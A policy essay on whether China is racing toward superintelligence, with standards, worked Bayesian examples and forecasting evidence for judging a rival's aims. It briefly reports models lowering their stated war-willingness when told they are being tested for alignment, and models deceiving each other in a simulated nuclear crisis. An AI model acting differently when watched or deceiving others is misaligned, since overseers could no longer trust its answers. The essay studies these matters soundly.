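China's state spending on AI is large but spread across many fields. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money was for chips, data and algorithms, but also for robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. OpenAI intended to spend about $100 billion a year on computing power alone through its Stargate project. The Believer notes that the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority and called large models a "strategic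 pillar" of national security. The Skeptic answers that state banks avoid risk and prefer mature technology. All these figures date from early 2025, and ChinaTalk warned that its account could soon be out of date.

China's investment in chips is weak evidence of whether it is racing to AGI. The third round of its national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, was worth $47 billion. But cars, phones, missiles and AI systems all need chips, and the United States has restricted China's supply since 2022, so Beijing had reason to build its own chip industry whichever of the three aims it had. The first round of the fund came in 2014, long before American officials began to worry about AGI.

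### Whether China is concentrating its computing power

A government racing to superintelligence would probably gather its best chips in a few places, at least if it shared the American belief that AGI will come from training ever larger models. China had not done so by early 2025. The country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, according to the estimate that ChinaTalk's Skeptic uses. That was in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were in many small clusters, a lot of them underused. In 2026 Transformer still reported no concerted government move to centralise computing power.

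The Believer says China would build giant clusters if American export controls did not keep the chips out. The controls certainly matter, but a shortage is also a reason to pool chips. A government that thought superintelligence was close would have little reason to leave scarce chips idle in the provinces. The scattered chips are therefore some of the strongest evidence against a state-led race.

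The evidence is weaker if Chinese officials expect AGI to come by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have AGI programmes that cover brain-inspired designs and causal reasoning. A country following this route might invest in robots and dozens of research groups, but so would a country seeking industrial strength. Even these local programmes emphasise uses such as health care, city management and self-driving cars.

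China's gap in computing power was still wide in late 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and is mainly evidence of what China can do. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so China might have a similar gap even if it badly wanted to win.

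Efforts to obtain restricted chips are equally ambiguous evidence of China's aims. The server diversion that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case suggests strong demand, but a chatbot company would want Nvidia's chips as much as a secret weapons laboratory would. Knowing who used the servers, and whether officials directed the purchases or only tolerated them, would be more informative.

### The companies

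The clearest statements of ambition come from the heads of Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a meeting called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026, where Tang and Yang spoke alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

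By November 2026, some Chinese laboratories were openly discussing AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they may be seeking a very profitable technology without expecting it to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has given an economic reason for pursuing AGI, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP.

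Chinese executives do not all agree about AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's most powerful AI is "far from AGI". Chinese investors have also been less willing than American ones to fund attempts to build it. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on cloud and AI infrastructure from 2025, while Amazon's capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion. By early 2025, Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot, and Microsoft had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI.

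A company's ambitions are evidence of the state's aims only if the state shares them or pays for them. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The Believer sees these meetings as serious recognition from the state. The Skeptic points out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had better seats at Xi's meeting, and that the government's next annual work report promoted AI applications, phones and computers. This evidence suggests that Beijing wanted to use DeepSeek's success but had not adopted the company's goal.

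ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially about government policy. It also criticises the question for treating China as one actor. Founders want to build AGI, officials want practical results, and investors hesitate between the two. The laboratories' ambitions still matter for American policy, because a laboratory could build a dangerous system even if the leadership had not chosen to race, and the Party could take over a successful project later.

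### The army

Outsiders know least about the aims of the People's Liberation Army. Anthropic reports that the army has bought commercial models, but those purchases would fit any of the three aims. The models already work, so an army can buy many of them without expecting superintelligence.

A race would seem much more likely if China's army reserved tens of thousands of the best chips to train a single model, or moved leading researchers from companies into a closed programme. ChinaTalk found no large national AGI project of any kind in early 2025. But a military project would be the easiest to hide, so this finding is less reassuring about the army than about the civilian ministries.

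### Reactions to the American calls for a slowdown

*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when Amodei and other American executives asked for a slowdown, Chinese officials called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and treated the appeals as an attempt to hold China back. Either a government in a race or one that feared American domination would reject such proposals, because Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with continued controls on chips. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on equal terms.

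Chinese institutions were also taking the danger seriously. On 10 September the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report. A few days later, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that policymakers in Beijing had already been working on some of the same dangers. China's own AI safety framework warns that AI development may become self-accelerating, according to Thorbecke.

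Other Chinese experts doubted that AI would soon be transformative. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the scholar Jiang Yuhao had argued in a policy journal that huge investment had raised productivity mainly among data-centre operators and software developers. People who hold this view have little reason to fear superintelligence or race to build it.

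In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. jacquesthibs cautions that some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", that the essay may express only the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

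The *Qiushi* essay is fairly good evidence that some people near the leadership take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. It appeared a few days before Xi met Trump, so it might have been partly a diplomatic signal. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members, and a warning meant only for Washington would more likely have come from the foreign ministry.

It is much weaker evidence that China will hold back. One reason to think Beijing was not racing was that its officials did not seem to believe in superintelligence. ChinaTalk's Believer had already argued that anyone who worries about extinction from AI must also believe that AI could become extremely powerful. Officials who now believe this have more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to want to be first if they expect none.

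American statements may affect which reason prevails. In the summer of 2025 Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear racing would have.

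### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice that autumn. Before they met in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). The two governments agreed to start a formal AI dialogue, with another session in November. China's foreign ministry called the summit's AI discussions "in-depth" and said all parties should seek consensus (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

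The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found that China's published record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

China's willingness to talk is some evidence that its leadership does not reject all contact, but a government in a race would also have reasons to attend talks. They can calm a rival, reveal its plans and reduce the risk of an accident without slowing anyone's research. A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions would limit how an army uses AI, but not how powerful the AI becomes. Beijing would reveal more about its aims by accepting or refusing a limit on training that applied equally to both countries and allowed inspections.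 Neither government has publicly offered the other such a limit, so nobody has yet tested the claim that China would refuse to stop.

### The missing facts

The most important unknowns are what Xi believes about superintelligence and whether his advisers would tell him if they disagreed. Foreigners also do not know the army's AI budget or whether the Party plans to take control of the laboratories, and they have no reliable list of who uses China's largest clusters. Any of these facts could change an assessment of China's aims. For example, a few large orders from the army could make scattered civilian spending look unimportant.

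ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that outsiders should watch for the government or major investors to start centralising resources and changing their public tone at the same time. By late 2026 the tone had begun to change in *Qiushi* and at Zhipu, but there was still little public sign of centralisation. Even if resources were centralised, outsiders could mistake a national cloud service for a race, as Arnold warned. To tell the difference, they would need to know whether the chips were training one enormous model or serving thousands of ordinary customers.

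## Better standards for modelling an adversary

Governments will usually have to choose an AI policy before they have facts like these. They can still reason about a rival more carefully than many of the officials and analysts in the earlier cases did. Six standards would help:

1. State separately what the rival's leaders want, what they believe, what risks they accept and what they control.
2. Keep at least three explanations of the rival's conduct in play.
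3. Write down in advance what each explanation predicts.
4. Draw the same conclusions from one's own conduct as from the rival's.
5. Check whether the policy would still make sense if the favoured explanation were wrong.
6. Give probabilities, and score them afterwards.

Good evidence supports keeping score. The case for the other standards rests more on logic and on past mistakes.

### Aims, beliefs, risks and control

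Suppose a rival country's leading laboratory starts a training run ten times as large as any before it. The country's leaders might want to dominate others. They might only want to be safe, but believe that another country is about to start a similar run. They might accept a higher risk of an accident for profit. Or the laboratory might have started the run without asking them. A threat could deter leaders who want dominance, and evidence could reassure leaders who are mistaken about the other country, but neither would achieve much if nobody in the government controlled the laboratory.

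An analyst can easily get one of these judgements right and another wrong. American analysts in 1962 understood that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba but misjudged the risks he would take to do it.

Analysts also need more than two explanations for a state's behaviour, because someone who considers only friends and enemies will count every unfriendly act as proof of enmity. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary*, which examines how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American leaders judged the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, distinguishes expansionist, opportunistic and status quo intentions. An opportunistic state would like more power but won't pursue it when it expects to lose too much by trying. It may seem satisfied while its neighbours are strong, then seem aggressive once they weaken, even though its aims haven't changed. In AI, it is also useful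 to consider that a rival may mainly want growth and exports.

### Predictions made in advance

Without a written prediction, people tend to fit new evidence to what they already think. Drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders' expectations strongly influenced how they interpreted an adversary's actions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still believed Soviet aims were expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev made major concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, continued to see Soviet leaders as merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan.

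Leaders also gave great weight to personal meetings. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote that he seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon". Intelligence services relied more on counting weapons, and their reasoning could be circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate how strong Soviet forces would be, and then used those estimates as evidence of the intentions. An analyst of AI would make the same mistake by assuming that China wants superintelligence, treating a new data centre as part of that effort, and then citing the data centre as proof of the aim.

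Yarhi-Milo's study shows that people who have not committed to predictions in advance can interpret the same act in many ways. It cannot show that advance predictions would have made the observers more accurate, because Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not judge which of them were right.

The prediction also has to be testable early enough to be useful. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany abandoned a 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Germany abandoned it in April 1939, a month after occupying Prague. Henderson's test could produce a clear result, but too late to help Britain much.

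A good test is also hard to fake. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) works out when a state can reassure another by making a gesture that is risky to itself. The gesture works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose a state can make a gesture that has an even chance of bringing cooperation and an even chance of leaving it 20 worse off. If a security seeker values cooperation at 50, the gesture is worth half of 50 minus half of 20, or 15. If an expansionist values cooperation at only 15, the gesture is worth −2.5, so only the security seeker makes it. Neither would make the gesture if the possible loss were 60, and both would if it were 10, so the gesture wouldn't show which kind of state had made it.

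In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But governments have far more at stake than people in a laboratory, and in Yarhi-Milo's historical cases, officials in the same government rarely agreed on what even a costly action meant.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know whether its rival in AI is expansionist, security-seeking or commercially driven. Its analysts start with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent (all numbers in this example are invented). They then learn that the rival has doubled its spending on domestic AI chips, which is ambiguous evidence because any of the three types might do this.

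The analysts use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. They multiply each starting probability by the chance that a rival of that type would have doubled its spending, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the expansionist, 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for the security seeker and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the commercial rival. They divide each result by the total, 0.72. The probability that the rival is an expansionist rises only from 30 to 33 per cent.

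The government next offers a six-month trial in which inspectors from each country monitor the other's largest data centres. An expansionist rival would be reluctant to accept, because the inspectors might expose its plans.

| Per cent (invented numbers) | Expansionist | Security seeker | Commercially driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Chance that it would double chip spending | 80 | 75 | 60 |
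| Probability after the spending | 33 | 42 | 25 |
| Chance that it would accept the trial | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Probability if the rival accepts | 8 | 61 | 31 |
| Probability if the rival refuses | 51 | 28 | 21 |

The rival's answer is much more informative than its spending, and could raise or lower the analysts' estimate of the probability that it is expansionist. But the answer is informative only if an expansionist would find it hard to fake compliance with the trial. If 40 per cent of expansionists would accept the trial and hide their work elsewhere, acceptance would reduce the probability that the rival is expansionist only to 26 per cent.

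The rival's analysts can use the same table. If they start with the same probabilities and see the first government double its chip spending, they should also become slightly more suspicious. An official who objects that this spending is obviously defensive needs to explain why the rival's spending is different. There may be a good reason, such as courts and elections that restrain only one of the governments. The official should then state that as a different starting probability, which other people can question. The analysts can also use the table to predict how the first government would look if it refused the rival's offer of the trial.

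The analysts now compare racing with two other policies. Holding a modest lead means staying somewhat ahead while using part of the lead for safety work. Verified restraint means limits on both countries, with inspections. The numbers are scores from 0 to 100 for how good each outcome would be for the government's own country.

| Policy (invented numbers) | If expansionist | If security seeker | If commercially driven | Expected value if the rival accepts the trial | Expected value if it refuses |
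|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 | 20 | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| Modest lead | 45 | 50 | 65 | 54 | 51 |
| Verified restraint | 20 | 80 | 75 | 74 | Not available |

Racing works best against an expansionist rival, which would misuse a victory, but even then it carries a serious risk of accident or war. Against a security seeker, it creates a race that the rival did not want. Verified restraint works well with the other two types of rival but leaves the country exposed to an expansionist that hides a project.

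If the rival accepts the trial, verified restraint has the highest expected value. If it refuses, inspections are impossible for now, and a modest lead is better than racing. With these values, racing would beat a modest lead only if the probability that the rival is expansionist were above 86 per cent.

An advocate of racing could fairly object to the value of 50. If racing against an expansionist were worth 80, because it nearly always prevented domination, the threshold would fall to 46 per cent. The refusal would then justify racing, since it raised the probability to 51 per cent. The example therefore shows that two people who agree about the rival can still disagree about policy because they expect different results from a race, but it doesn't prove that racing is wrong.

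The analysts should also ask what happens if their favoured explanation is wrong. After an acceptance, they think the rival is probably a security seeker, but there is an 8 per cent chance that it is an expansionist, in which case restraint is worth only 20. They could limit the damage by keeping researchers and spare chips ready to resume work. Suppose this raised the value of restraint against an expansionist to 35 but lowered it by 5 against each other type of rival. The expected value would fall from 74 to 70, which many governments would accept to make a mistake much less damaging.

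### Whether forecasts can be accurate

Vague words can hide important disagreements. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable. A number would have avoided the confusion, and his advisers could have scored it against the outcome.

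The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. In the example, the analysts should give the rival a 41 per cent chance of accepting the trial. If it accepts, they score about 0.35. A colleague who was certain that the rival was expansionist would have said 10 per cent and scored 0.81. One result proves little, but a long series of forecasts would show whose picture of the rival was more useful.

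Intelligence analysts can do well by this measure. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

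The analysts were also too cautious. On average, things they called 75 per cent likely happened more often than that, and Mandel and Barnes could make the forecasts more accurate by changing 75 per cent to 90 per cent and adjusting other probabilities similarly. The unit could not have discovered this without comparing its forecasts with what happened. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), by the same researchers, examined another 3,622 forecasts. The ones they could score used words such as "likely", which they translated into numbers, and these forecasts were also accurate but too cautious.

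However, the forecasts in the first study covered no more than about a year, and many concerned events that were fairly easy to predict. The main results also leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened. The evidence supports turning claims about motives into predictions about visible events in the next few months, because analysts predict such events well and can learn from their mistakes. It doesn't show that analysts can tell what a foreign leader will want in ten years.

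Training and teamwork also improve forecasting. In a two-year forecasting tournament, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds* reports that teams did about 10 per cent better than people working alone, and that people with training in probability also did better.

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which resembles several of the standards proposed here. The analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method looks rigorous but can fail because it doesn't count supporting evidence. A hypothesis that four facts strongly support and a fifth strongly contradicts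 will rank below one with almost nothing in its favour and only one weak objection.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, describe a trial in which 50 intelligence analysts either used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or worked in their own way. The analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four imaginary tribes, based on the size of the tribes and 12 facts about him. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. Analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

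The ACH users were better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. They were also less likely to consider how common each tribe was. Simple arithmetic improved accuracy much more than ACH did. Scaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and then averaging the probabilities of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent.

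This was one small trial of mostly inexperienced analysts, and the imaginary man had taken a truth serum, whereas a foreign government may lie. Still, the poor results suggest that listing several hypotheses is not enough. Analysts also have to start from how common each kind of rival is, count evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it, and make the probabilities add up to 100%. Applying Bayes' rule involves all three steps, but it cannot correct bad inputs.

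### Language models as stand-ins for foreign leaders

According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the CIA has built a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. A government could use such a tool to ask how a rival's leader would respond to an offer or a threat. Published tests do not yet show that the answers would be reliable. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that directly tested AI on statecraft, seven of them in strategy games. They acknowledge that governments may have run secret tests.

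The most encouraging result comes from Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They gave GPT-4o, an older model, foreign-policy problems that human volunteers had already faced. One problem tested whether people dislike a proposal more when it comes from an adversary. The simulated people's responses changed in the same direction as the volunteers' in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons between groups. Such simulations could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but the volunteers were ordinary people, not heads of government.

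Models do less well at matching the choices of particular people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with students at American universities in simulated crises, including one over Taiwan. In the first round, each model chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, which is about what random guessing would achieve, since each choice had three to six options.

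The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned like an adversary. A government that relied on them might therefore underestimate an expansionist rival. But models can behave differently in other set-ups. Solopova and colleagues cite an experiment by Payne in which models playing opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis deceived each other and reasoned about each other's beliefs.

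Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect models' answers too much. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and say how willing they were to start a war. Their average answer was about 21 out of 100, but it fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of victory was the most important factor for 17 of the models without that sentence and for only eight with it. A real leader's decision would not depend on the added sentence, so an analyst would not know which answer to believe.

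Researchers cannot easily fix this by comparing models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ranks models' choices about escalation and arms control but has no correct or human answers to compare them with. For now, a model is better used to suggest explanations that analysts have missed than to give probabilities. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on narrower tasks, such as mapping who the actors are, what they want and what constrains them, with people making the final judgement. That would also help with the first of the six standards.

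### Preparing for the worst

A leader may object that a government has a duty to prepare for the worst rival, not the most likely one, because domination might be permanent. Yoder and Haynes describe a stronger view, held by scholars known as offensive realists, that states have to assume the worst about each other and so compete endlessly, even when they mean no harm.

Yarhi-Milo found that leaders do not always do this. That alone is hardly reassuring, since Chamberlain was one of those who didn't. But preparing for the worst rival is different from avoiding the worst outcome. In the worked example, the worst rival is the expansionist, and racing is the best policy against it. Racing has its worst outcome, worth only 20, when the rival is a frightened security seeker. A government that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose the modest lead, which is worth at least 45 whatever the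 rival is like.

The danger of domination should count heavily in the value a government assigns to outcomes, not in its estimate of their probability. A government that thinks domination would be ten times as bad as an accident can give it ten times the weight and recalculate. If it treats an 8 per cent chance as a certainty, as the "one percent doctrine" before the Iraq war would have required, it ignores the other 92 per cent. If its rival does the same, the security dilemma gets worse.

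Worst-case planning makes sense for affordable precautions that threaten nobody, such as protecting a power grid from hackers. It is much harder to justify when the precaution creates a new danger, as racing does.

### Whether secrecy makes this guesswork

The other objection is that the probabilities are guesses presented as mathematics. Pozniak and Sania explain that foreign policy is hard to evaluate because governments hide their preferences, deceive each other, and can never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A number such as 30 per cent can also make a weak judgement look scientific, especially after it has been repeated in several briefings.

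The objection is right that the numbers are guesses, but an official who says that China will never stop is also guessing, and is in effect giving a probability of 100 per cent. Writing the guess down lets other people see which part of it they disagree with.

Analysts can also test how much their uncertainty matters by trying a range of numbers. In the worked example, suppose the starting probability of an expansionist could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, and the ratio between the other two types stays fixed. If the rival refuses the trial, the probability of an expansionist rises to between 21 and 78 per cent. Throughout that range, a modest lead is still better than racing, so the analysts can give advice without settling the starting probability.

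If racing against an expansionist is worth 80, however, the best response to a refusal changes once the starting probability passes about 26 per cent. Uncertainty about the rival then matters a great deal, and so does the estimate of what a race would achieve. That estimate depends partly on how safely a country's own laboratories would work under pressure, which its government can investigate without espionage.
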